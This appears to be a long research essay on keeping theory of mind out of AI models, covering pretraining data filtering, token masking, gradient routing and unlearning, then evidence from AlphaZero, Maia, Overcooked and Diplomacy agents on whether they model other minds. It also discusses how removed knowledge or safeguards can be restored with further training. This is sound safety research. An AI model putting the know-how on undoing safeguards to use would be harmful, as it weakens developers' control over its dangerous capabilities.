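No one seems to have published an attempt to train a strong engineering model while keeping theory of mind out of it. Researchers have kept other subjects out of language models, mostly medicine and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, by removing text about them from the pretraining data. Those models performed fairly poorly on the removed subjects, with little or no loss on others. Theory of mind will probably be harder to keep out, because it is more a skill than a body of facts, and because people reveal what they believe and want in almost everything they write, including bug reports.

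Filtering is an attempt at separation in learning. If it worked, nobody would have to find and disable the right neurons afterwards.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Developers who filter data divide it into two parts. The forget set is the material behind the ability they want to keep out, and the retain set is the material behind the abilities that must survive. Filtering whole documents takes four steps:

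1. People or a strong language model label a sample of documents "forget" or "retain".
2. Developers train a small classifier to predict these labels.
3. The classifier gives every document in the training data a score.
4. Developers discard the documents that score above a threshold and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the forget set but throws away more harmless text.

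Many documents mix material developers want to keep with material they want to filter out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of an article about growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Token filtering labels each token instead, and developers can then use loss masking or removal on the medical tokens. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so they never reach the model.

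Suppose a bug report reads, "Ravi thought the timeout was in seconds, so he set it to 30. The unit is milliseconds." A document filter aimed at theory of mind would remove the whole report, including the second sentence, which an engineering model needs. A token filter could hide the first sentence and keep the second.

### Models that never learned medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to preserve. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' scores in biology and had no effect on their scores in less related subjects.

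To measure how much a model had missed, they asked how little compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

Suppose that unfiltered models reach the following losses. The numbers are invented.

| Compute | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
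| 100 | 3.20 |
| 10,000 | 2.56 |

If a filtered model trained with 10,000 units of compute has a loss of 3.20, and an unfiltered model could match it with 100 units, the slowdown is 100. On this curve, a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a loss of about 3.02. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a loss of about 3.93, hardly better than that of an unfiltered model trained with one unit.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of around 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows with roughly the square of a model's size. A model with a 7,000-fold slowdown is therefore about as good at medical text as an ordinary model 84 times smaller, with some 21 million parameters. That is smaller than any model they trained, so the 7,000 figure presumably comes from extrapolating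 the curve below their smallest model.

A slowdown only delays theory of mind. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters and a 30-fold slowdown in theory of mind would track beliefs about as well as an ordinary model with 180 billion, which is surely quite well. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it would be comparable to a model with 12 billion, about the size at which OLMo 2 began to get the hardest false-belief stories right. The slowdown for medicine grew with model size, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether the slowdown for theory of mind would too.

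### Keeping out knowledge of weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and tried to keep out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter simply discarded any document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions asked without a list of options, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

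The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed. When a finished model is instead trained to suppress dangerous knowledge, a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo the safeguard. Rathi and Radford similarly found that their largest model needed 13 times as many tokens to return to the ordinary level in medicine after token removal as after a leading method of unlearning (training a finished model to forget).

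But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had not learned certain dangerous facts in training, could still read, reason about and use those facts when the prompt included them. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about information in the prompt may be most of what a developer wants to remove.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would get 25. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten chance. Tests of code, prose and general knowledge showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so the experiment is weak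 evidence about how well filtering would work on a model that knows a lot.

### Confining an ability to parameters that developers can delete

Filtering depends on labels, and some of the labels will be wrong. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to reduce the effect of those errors. Developers keep the forget set (the data labeled for removal) in the training data but reserve some of the network's parameters for learning from it, then delete those parameters after training.

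In a network with just two parameters, suppose the general one starts at 0.50 and the reserved one at 0.20. A training example produces a gradient of 0.3 for the general parameter and 0.4 for the reserved one, and the program subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its parameter. Ordinary training would move the parameters to 0.47 and 0.16. If the example has a "forget" label, the program sets the general parameter's gradient to zero, so that parameter stays at 0.50 and only the reserved one changes.

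The reserved parameters should soon become good at predicting the kind of text to be forgotten. They would then already predict much of any such passage that lacks a label, leaving less for the general parameters to learn. In December 2025 Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version of routing by removing one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining than either data filtering or the earlier form of routing. Undoing the removal took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with a standard unlearning method.

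Routing would avoid a weakness of the MiCRo models, whose modules all began as copies of layers that had already learned about people. It would also produce two models from one training run, one with the reserved parameters and one without, allowing a clean comparison. However, routing can only confine what the general parameters wouldn't learn from the retained text. If a model tracks beliefs with the same lookbacks that it uses for program variables, the general parameters will learn those lookbacks from code, however carefully developers label the stories.

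### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering training data has worked less well for behaviour than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' experiments in which models trained with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They guess that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require any particular fact.

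In the ways that matter here, theory of mind looks more like rudeness than like an unusual mutation in a virus, though it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Nobody can work out such a mutation without evidence about it. The idea that people act on what they believe applies to millions of situations, and a model could learn it from any large sample of them.

Some knowledge about people is like medical knowledge in that a developer could probably filter it out. Removing textbooks on negotiation, accounts of famous frauds and research on cognitive biases might produce a model that knows much less about how to manipulate someone. This would be worthwhile, especially since language models may persuade through rhetoric without planning around anyone's beliefs. The model would still be able to predict where Sally will look for her marble.

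### Beliefs in bug reports

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far about where a model's social abilities come from. It sorts 5.68 million documents from OLMo 3's training data by topic and format, and counts words about mental states in many of the resulting categories. The table gives some of the counts.

| Kind of text | Mental-state words per 1,000 |
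|---|---|
| Social life, question-and-answer forums | 15.6 |
| Software development, user reviews | 7.2 |
| *Average for the whole sample* | 5.1 |
| Software development, content listings | 4.7 |
| Science and technology, tutorials | 3.4 |
| Science and technology, academic writing | 1.4 |
| Science and technology, documentation | 0.9 |
| Industrial documentation | 0.6 |

Technical text varies enormously. Reviews of developers' software contain more talk about minds than the average web page, while industrial manuals contain very little.

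Even so, the rule from *Deep Ignorance* would discard too much text here, because it would remove every document with two or more mental-state words. If those words fell at random, a document with an average of *m* of them would contain fewer than two with probability e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). For a typical page of 1,000 words, *m* is 5.1, so the rule would discard about 96 per cent of such pages. Industrial manuals use these words less often but average 5,738 words in length, so *m* is 3.7 and the rule would discard 88 per cent of them. In practice the words cluster, so it would discard fewer documents, but any usable filter would still have to work on sentences or tokens.

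Counting mental-state words also misses much of what a filter has to catch. "Dana drilled the holes where revision B put them" contains no such word, although Dana's mistaken belief explains the action. "The function expects a string" would be counted because of "expects," though it doesn't describe a mind. From a code comment such as "don't rename this, billing still reads the old field," a programmer can learn something useful about the software and what another team doesn't know, both from the same few words.

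A model can learn from even the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Their own best classifier disagreed with their labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Discarding text more aggressively compensated for a poor classifier but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. Removing what the model still learned may not be possible after training, either. According to Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, researchers who studied one of its models found that the more often a fact appears in pretraining, the harder it is to erase later.

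### Which text teaches which part of theory of mind?

Matlin and colleagues also estimated how much each category of text influenced OLMo 3's answers on four tests. One was *SocialIQA* (2019), a set of 38,000 questions about everyday situations, including questions about how other people will feel after something happens. The others covered science reasoning, scientific knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences. The pattern of influence for SocialIQA correlated only weakly with the patterns for the other three tests (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated strongly with one another (0.76 to 0.86).

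This suggests that social reasoning has sources of its own, such as forums, literature and customer support, which would make filtering easier. But industrial documentation came second among the 576 categories that helped with SocialIQA. It also helped with nearly everything else, so it probably contributes general competence, which a model would need for social questions too. Removing all conversational writing might also make an engineering model reason less well. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that conversational writing had more influence on both tests of reasoning, including the scientific one, than on the tests of knowledge.

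Influence scores are only estimates, so Matlin and colleagues also trained the finished model to forget documents from one topic at a time. Forgetting text about social life lowered its accuracy on questions about hints, faux pas and odd behaviour by 12 or 24 percentage points, depending on how they scored the answers. Forgetting text about science, mathematics and technology did not clearly change its accuracy on those questions.

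Forgetting social life also had no clear effect on simple false-belief questions. Perhaps belief tracking draws on so many kinds of text that losing one topic hardly matters, which would fit the evidence that models track beliefs with general-purpose mechanisms. Alternatively, the test may have been too insensitive to detect a loss. OLMo 2 at the same size got nearly all of the hardest false-belief stories wrong, so the model may have had little of this ability to lose. If the first explanation is right, removing social text would impair a model's grasp of what a client means by "feel safe" well before it impaired its ability to work out which drawing a fitter is using.

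### Inferring what the filter removed

A model can sometimes work out a fact that no training document states. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No document named the city, yet the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about it. No single distance identified the city, so a filter for documents that reveal it would have removed nothing.

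Engineering records contain many similar hints about minds. If a filter deleted every sentence that says what somebody thought, the history of a software project would still show that people who had received a message about a change used the new version, while people who hadn't kept using the old one. A model can predict the next entry more easily if it tracks who has been told what, and that tracking is most of what a false-belief task requires. Token removal might even leave a clue, because a placeholder always appears where the text had described someone's thinking.

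The comparison with Paris exaggerates the danger in one respect. Treutlein and colleagues' model had already learned about Paris and only had to recognise it, and they found even this unreliable, especially in smaller models. A model with no concept of belief would have to form one, which is a much bigger step. It might instead learn only the rule "people use the last version they were sent". That rule predicts behaviour without representing anyone's mind, and training on the project's history might reward nothing more.

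### "Your feelings are valid"

Pretraining a model on everything and filtering only the post-training data would be much cheaper, but an experiment by J Rosser and Lee suggests that this often fails even for superficial habits. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that had finished pretraining and a second stage heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. After they trained it on 25,000 examples of an assistant's responses, it tended to tell distressed users that their feelings were valid.

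Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples, or about 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee used several methods to rank all the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the habit, then removed the top 10 per cent and trained again. The model used the phrase at least as often as it did when they removed 10 per cent at random. They got similar results for most of the other habits they studied, such as presenting both sides of an argument.

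The ranking methods can work on other data. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave generally when used for training. A language model acting as judge found 97 per cent of the bad examples, and removing everything it flagged reduced the misbehaviour from 18.7 per cent of answers to zero.

Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits, though it produced less talk of feelings being valid. Rosser and Lee suggest that either every kind of example contributes slightly to each habit, or the model had already learned what assistants are like and post-training only switched it into that role. They favour the second explanation. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for talk of feelings being valid, when they started from a version of the model from before the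 training stage with worked reasoning.

The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which filtering reduced and training on code alone didn't produce. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also reports success with filtering, in this case on OLMo 2, which had begun to comply with some harmful requests during post-training. Removing the examples that a probe flagged and then retraining significantly reduced this compliance. So filtering post-training data can work when the behaviour comes from that data.

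Rosser and Lee's result is limited evidence, because a stock phrase about feelings isn't theory of mind and they used a lightweight, partial form of post-training. It still counts against taking a model pretrained on human text and post-training it only on engineering problems. The model would keep what it learned about people in pretraining, and technical post-training might even make that knowledge easier to use. Developers would have to filter the data from the start of pretraining.

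### The missing experiment

A direct test would pretrain otherwise identical models with and without text that teaches theory of mind, then compare how well they do engineering. Labeling the text is the hardest part. A sentence should go into the forget set if a reader could explain or predict it only by attributing a belief, desire or intention to someone. This rule would include a sentence about Dana drilling holes in the wrong place, but not one about a function that "expects" a string. A strong language model could label each sentence in a sample, which would then be used to train a classifier. Sentence-level labels could be enough, since Rathi and Radford found that classifiers trained on them filtered almost as well as those trained on token-level labels.

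It would be safer to choose the classifier by training small models on the data each candidate leaves in, and seeing which model learns least about beliefs, than by comparing the classifiers' scores on invented examples. Chen and colleagues relied on such scores at first, and adding their best-scoring classifier to the filter slightly raised, rather than lowered, the model's performance on questions about weapons.

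The retain set would contain code, standards, manuals, textbooks and bug reports, with the forget sentences hidden. Four versions of the data would make the results interpretable:

- *Unfiltered*: everything stays in.
- *Filtered*: a placeholder replaces every token of the forget set.
- *Random*: placeholders replace the same number of tokens, chosen at random from the same kinds of document.
- *Rewritten*: impersonal statements replace the forget sentences, so that "Ravi thought the timeout was in seconds" becomes "the timeout is not in seconds".

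The random version shows how much damage comes from losing text alone, and the rewritten version shows whether the filter harmed engineering competence by removing technical facts along with the beliefs. A fifth version could use gradient routing.

The unfiltered model has to be good at tracking beliefs, or filtering will have no ability to prevent. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' tests, only the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters did well on the hardest stories, so the largest models should be about that size, with smaller ones at 1, 7 and 13 billion to show the trend. OLMo's training data would be suitable because it is public, so researchers can check that it doesn't contain the test stories. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 32 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens need about 10²⁴ operations. On chips that manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second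 and rent for two dollars an hour, that is about 1.3 million dollars per model, and a large laboratory could easily afford four.

After pretraining, each model would train only on engineering problems that a program can check, and the researchers would test it before and after this training. The engineering tests should start from finished specifications and include long tasks, such as designing a truss to a set of limits or finding a fault in a large program. The theory-of-mind tests should use matched questions about a mistaken person, an outdated drawing and an outdated variable. These questions should avoid the word "thinks" and include versions in which nothing is out of date. Separate questions should cover what people want. The researchers should then use probes to check whether a model that answers badly still represents beliefs internally, as Maia-2 represented good chess moves that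 it didn't play.

The table shows how to read the main outcomes, comparing the filtered model with the random one.

| Questions about people | Drawings and variables | Engineering | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Same | Same | A model can learn engineering from text without belief tracking |
| Same | Same | Same | The filter missed too much, or the model inferred the rest |
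| Near chance | Worse | Worse | The abilities share machinery, or the filter removed text that teaches both |
| Near chance | Same | Worse | Understanding authors helps a model learn engineering, or the filter removed technical facts |

The first outcome would be strong evidence for separation in learning, particularly if the slowdown in belief tracking grew from the smallest models to the largest. If it shrank, an even larger model would probably learn to track beliefs anyway. In the last two rows, the rewritten version matters most. If rewriting restores the engineering scores while scores on questions about people stay near chance, the filter lowered them only by removing useful facts. Otherwise, the case that engineering and theory of mind are hard to separate in learning becomes much stronger.

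Even the first outcome would need two more checks. One is to add a page to the prompt explaining, with a few worked examples, that people act on what they believe, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* readily used knowledge given to them in the prompt. The other is to train the filtered model on stories like Sally's and count the steps until it does as well as the unfiltered one. If a few hundred steps were enough, the filtered model would have been missing little more than the rule that people believe what they see, and anyone with a copy of the model could restore that rule in an afternoon.

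## Do scientific and game-playing systems trained without human text model minds?

Systems that learn only from data about nature, or only from the rules of a game, probably don't model minds, because nothing in their training rewards it. Hardly anyone seems to have tested this directly, and the best evidence comes from games. Programs that learned by playing against themselves can outplay every human, yet they predict ordinary people's moves poorly and often get in people's way when cooperating with them. But a system can learn about other agents without human text. One that trains with varied partners can learn to tell them apart, and some of these systems work well with people despite having learned nothing from human data.

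### What the systems learn from

AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It learned to do this mainly from shapes that laboratories had measured. GraphCast, also from DeepMind, learned to forecast the weather from 39 years of global records, and the Arc Institute's Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA in a vast collection of genomes. Suppose *x* is the input to such a system, *y* is the right answer, and *B* is everything that anyone believes. Then, at least very nearly,

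*P*(*y* | *x*, *B*) = *P*(*y* | *x*)

Once a protein's amino acid sequence is known, biologists' beliefs about the protein add no information about its shape. Representing those beliefs would not help a network predict shapes, so training does not favor learning them. By contrast, the next sentence of a bug report may well depend on whether an engineer knows that the timeout is in milliseconds.

The equation is only approximate because people choose what to measure. Biologists study some proteins more than others, and a network could learn a slight bias towards the kinds they prefer to study. That would be a model of people in the broadest sense, much like learning a puzzle-setter's taste for symmetry, but it would not help the network deceive anyone.

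The argument so far is about incentives, and it would be hard to confirm by experiment. AlphaFold can't be given a false-belief test because its inputs can describe only molecules. For the same reason, researchers can't probe it for beliefs, since a probe needs examples in which somebody believes something.

Other systems learn from rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices by playing a single-player game, so it has no opponent whose mind it could model. Each move stands for one multiplication, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. In 2022 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications, using arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. The best method known before then needed 49.

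AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned to play against an opponent by playing against itself, starting with random moves. In this self-play, both players see the whole board, so neither can have a false belief about where the pieces are, and both use the same network, so neither is stronger.

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, learned from about 100 million synthetic examples. A program drew random diagrams, deduced everything it could about them, and worked backwards to produce theorems with proofs. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People designed the notation and the rules of deduction but didn't write any of the proofs it learned from.

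AlphaProof was trained on human text, although in the last stage of its training it learned by searching for proofs that a computer could check. Its network had first learned to predict code and mathematics that people wrote, and a language model had translated human problems into formal statements for it to prove. Programmers' comments describe what they expected and what they misunderstood, so the argument about proteins doesn't apply to AlphaProof.

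### Chess learned from people and chess learned alone

Chess allows something close to a controlled comparison, because some networks have learned it from human games and others from self-play.

The network that Karvonen trained on 16 million human games learned to estimate how strong the players were. A probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The same probe got 69.3 per cent on a copy of the network with random parameters, so about 21 points of its accuracy came from training.

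The network also used this estimate. Karvonen derived a vector that points from weak play towards strong play and added it to the activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Without the vector, the network may have predicted more bad moves because the random moves looked like those of bad players. In ordinary games, subtracting the vector cut the win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent.

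McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on a network trained without human games. They tested for a long list of human chess concepts, from simple ones, such as having both bishops, to complicated ones, such as king safety, and found many of them. Early in training, the network's judgement of a position depended mostly on how many pieces each side had, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

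AlphaZero therefore arrived at much of what people know about chess without learning from people. But the study doesn't show whether AlphaZero models its opponent, because every concept on the list is a function of the position. The concept "threats", for example, includes a rook's attack on a queen whether or not anybody has noticed it.

Karvonen's rating probe would be a better test. Researchers could run AlphaZero's network on human games and check whether the probe predicts the players' ratings better than it would with a randomly initialized network. The input includes the last eight positions, which contain some evidence of how well each side has been playing, but self-play does little to train the network to use that evidence because both sides are always equally strong. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), in which four leading grandmasters studied new concepts from AlphaZero,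 notes that the program learns to evaluate positions on the assumption of optimal play. Under that assumption, an estimate of the opponent's strength is unnecessary.

Behaviour provides better evidence. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often chess engines choose the move that a human player made. They tested Stockfish, which at the time used evaluation rules designed by experts; Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero; and their own Maia, which has much the same kind of network as Leela but was trained on human games. (Maia-2, the network that plays worse than it could, is a successor to Maia.) Each version of Maia was trained on 12 million games by players of similar strength. For players rated from 1100 to 1900, the table shows which rating each engine predicted best and how often it was right.

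| Engine | Players it predicts best | Moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 1200 | 50.8 |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1500 | 1700 | 52.2 |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 1900 | 52.9 |
| Leela, medium strength | 1400 | 40.2 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0 |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 1900 | 41.1 |

Maia predicted human moves better than any other engine, and each version did best on players close to the strength it had trained on. Leela's accuracy hardly changed with the player's strength. Its medium version predicted about 40 per cent of moves correctly for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900.

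Leela's 46 per cent accuracy in matching human moves more likely reflects how often people play good moves than any knowledge of people. When one move is clearly best, such as recapturing a piece, a strong engine and an average player will usually both find it. Stopping Leela's training early made it weaker but not more human, because its mistakes differed from those people make.

Because Maia and Leela have similar networks, most of the difference between them presumably comes from the data. Twelve million games of self-play take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength, while the same number of human games teaches Maia what people at a particular level tend to do. Human games can teach a network about more than moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which models how long people think and when they resign.

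Chess shows that a system can reach superhuman skill in a demanding technical field while knowing very little about how people behave in it, although chess isn't engineering. Maia has a model of how people play, which Leela lacks, but that model isn't theory of mind.

### Why ignorance of people rarely loses a game

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why a program that can't predict people can still beat them in competition but fails when it has to cooperate with them.

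Let *R*(*a*, *h*) be the program's reward if it makes move *a* and the human replies with *h*. In a competitive game with two players, the program assumes the worst reply and chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

min over *h* of *R*(*a*, *h*)

If the human replies in some other way, the program gets at least as many points as it predicted. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the program predicts 3 points but gets 7 because the human blunders.

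In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so the program assumes the best reply and chooses the move with the highest value of

max over *h* of *R*(*a*, *h*)

When the program cooperates with a human, it can never score higher than it predicts, and it may score much lower. In the matching example, it starts a plan worth 8 points, but the human doesn't follow the plan, and both players get 1. The loss comes from a wrong assumption about the other player, whereas in competition the same kind of mistake leads to a higher score than predicted.

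Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others alongside a simple network that imitated people. They then paired each kind of agent with a second imitation network trained on different human games.

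The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves but far worse with the imitation human. Agents that had trained with an imitation did much better with it than the self-play agents did. The pattern was the same but weaker with 60 real people, perhaps because people learn to work around a partner that doesn't adapt to them. The agents trained with an imitation scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best self-play agents in the other two.

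In a kitchen with two pots, a self-play agent used only the top one. It waited for the person to serve soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a kitchen shaped like a ring, self-play agents acted as if everyone would go round in a particular direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. Carroll and colleagues also confirmed that these agents' own choices poorly predicted what people would do next.

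These results are good evidence that self-play agents lack a model of human players. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because the knowledge that helped the other agents was crude. It came from a network with two small layers, trained on only about eight games per kitchen, and it amounted to a summary of how people tend to move around. Both cooks can also see the whole kitchen, so neither has a false belief about what is in the pot.

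### Seven players and no agreed conventions

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. To win, they have to cooperate temporarily with some of their rivals. In the no-press version, players can't talk, and they all reveal their moves at once. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support order has to match the attack exactly, so each player has to guess what the other will do.

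*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA, trained entirely by self-play. DORA beat top human players in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, with an average score of 87 per cent over 26 games, or 78 per cent after an adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. The argument about competition predicts this result.

The results were different in the full game, where Bakhtin and colleagues played one agent against six copies of another. If the two agents were equally good, the lone one would score a seventh of the total, or 14.3 per cent. SearchBot and DipNet both learned from human games, and SearchBot is much stronger than DipNet.

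| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8 |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5 |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2 |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3 |

DORA's poor result in the first row may reflect unfamiliar conventions rather than a failure to understand people, or at least programs that play like people. SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs, and two DORAs from separate training runs did badly together. Those two had learned in the same way and had no human minds to misunderstand, but each training run had settled on its own conventions, such as which of two armies attacks and which supports, much as countries differ in which side of the road they drive on.

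DORA also scored well above an equal share against six DipNets, so it could compete with human-like players. The agent that started from human games and then improved by self-play did best against SearchBot, but it scored only 3.2 per cent against six DORAs.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds on a remedy that adds knowledge of people without giving up strength. The agent tries to maximise

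expected score − λ × (distance between its play and a network that imitates people)

If λ is zero, the agent ignores how people play, and if λ is very large, it copies them. With a suitable value in between, agents can predict human moves at least as well as pure imitation and still play much better. The improvement depends on human games, so the self-play agents' problem was at least partly a lack of data about people. However, learning people's conventions, such as which side of the road they drive on, is easier than learning what they believe, and the *Diplomacy* results don't show that agents need to learn beliefs.

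### Working with people without learning from them

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that agents don't have to learn about people to work with them in *Overcooked*. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that this learning would be necessary.

The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play, each starting from different random parameters, so they settled on different habits. They saved three copies of each agent, from the beginning, middle and end of training, which gave them 96 partners ranging from useless to expert. Then they froze these partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Since the frozen partners no longer learned, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

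In games with 114 people, this agent scored higher than one trained with a program that imitated people, and the participants preferred it. Training with partners of varied skill greatly improved its play. When paired with a program that imitated a human, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups, compared with 4.7 for a version trained without beginner and intermediate partners. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

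An agent trained by this method can adapt to a partner who is slow or takes another route round the kitchen, but not to one with different aims. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Agents trained to score points all make onion soup, so an agent trained only with them has no experience of partners with other aims. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it.

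Training on varied tasks can partly replace training with varied partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) returned to plain self-play, which had failed in the earlier experiments, but gave their agent a different kitchen each time, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ of them. Carroll and colleagues had mentioned that training across many kitchens might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of cooperating.

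The agent trained across many kitchens was tested with eighty people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher with them than an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, which had practised in those kitchens. A third kind of agent, which had also practised there and had learned to predict its partners' actions, scored highest. But people rated the agent trained across many kitchens above both of the others for qualities such as adaptability, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues think it had learned general norms, such as keeping out of the way. An agent can follow a norm like that with nearly everyone without knowing what they are thinking.

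These results make how well a system works with people weaker evidence of how much it has learned about them. If users find an engineering system cooperative, a developer couldn't conclude from this that it has learned about minds. The developer also couldn't assume that a system trained without human data will be very bad at working with people, and so unable to influence them.

### What agents learn about one another

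Some systems learn to represent their partners without being explicitly trained to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained *Overcooked* agents with partners that varied in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup. Each agent could decide which job its partner did, and was rewarded only for the soup the pair delivered.

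A probe of the agent's memory could estimate how fast the partner was at each job, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the agent's memory changed to match, and it reassigned the jobs. The agent could also handle partners it had not encountered in training.

When the agent couldn't choose its partner's job, its memory contained much less about the partner's speed, even less than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner. This fits the general pattern that a network learns about differences between other agents if those differences exist in its training and affect what it should do. Karvonen's network learned from players of many strengths, while AlphaZero trained only against itself.

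Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found the same contrast within a single game. They combined the two earlier methods, training an agent in many kitchens with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of the partners' training. They also trained the agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five other kinds of agent.

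A probe predicted how far the agent's partner had got in its training, and became more accurate as the game went on. The same kind of probe could not predict this from an agent that had learned by self-play across many kitchens. The first agent also acted on its estimate. In one position, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, because it could expect the partner to help fill that pot. If the partner was a beginner, it used the other pot so that at least one soup would get started.

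Zhang and colleagues then used the probe while people played. The players it classed as most skilled reported, on average, the most experience of *Overcooked*, though the relationship was loose. So an agent that had never learned from people had formed a representation that contained some information about them. But the representation covers broad skill, and Zhang and colleagues say that it doesn't capture what a particular partner intends to do next.

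Neither study could have shown belief tracking, because a partner's speed or skill isn't a belief and both players see the same events. A version of *Overcooked* that hides part of the kitchen would allow a proper test. Researchers could have the agent empty a pot while its partner can't see the pot, then check whether the agent's memory records that the partner still expects to find soup there.

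Tasks with hidden information might well reward something like modeling other minds. In the card game *Hanabi*, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. According to Carroll and colleagues, agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. This convention works because the agents' choices depend on which player has which information, though no human would understand it at once. That dependence is a large part of what a false-belief test measures, and it arose without any human text.

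Still, beliefs may be much harder for a network to learn than skill. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network trained explicitly to infer agents' desires and beliefs from their movements. For each agent, it had to fill in 24 entries saying whether the agent believed something was open or closed. It got 76.1 per cent of them right. Answering "open" every time would have scored at least 79 per cent, because at most five of the 24 entries were ever "closed".

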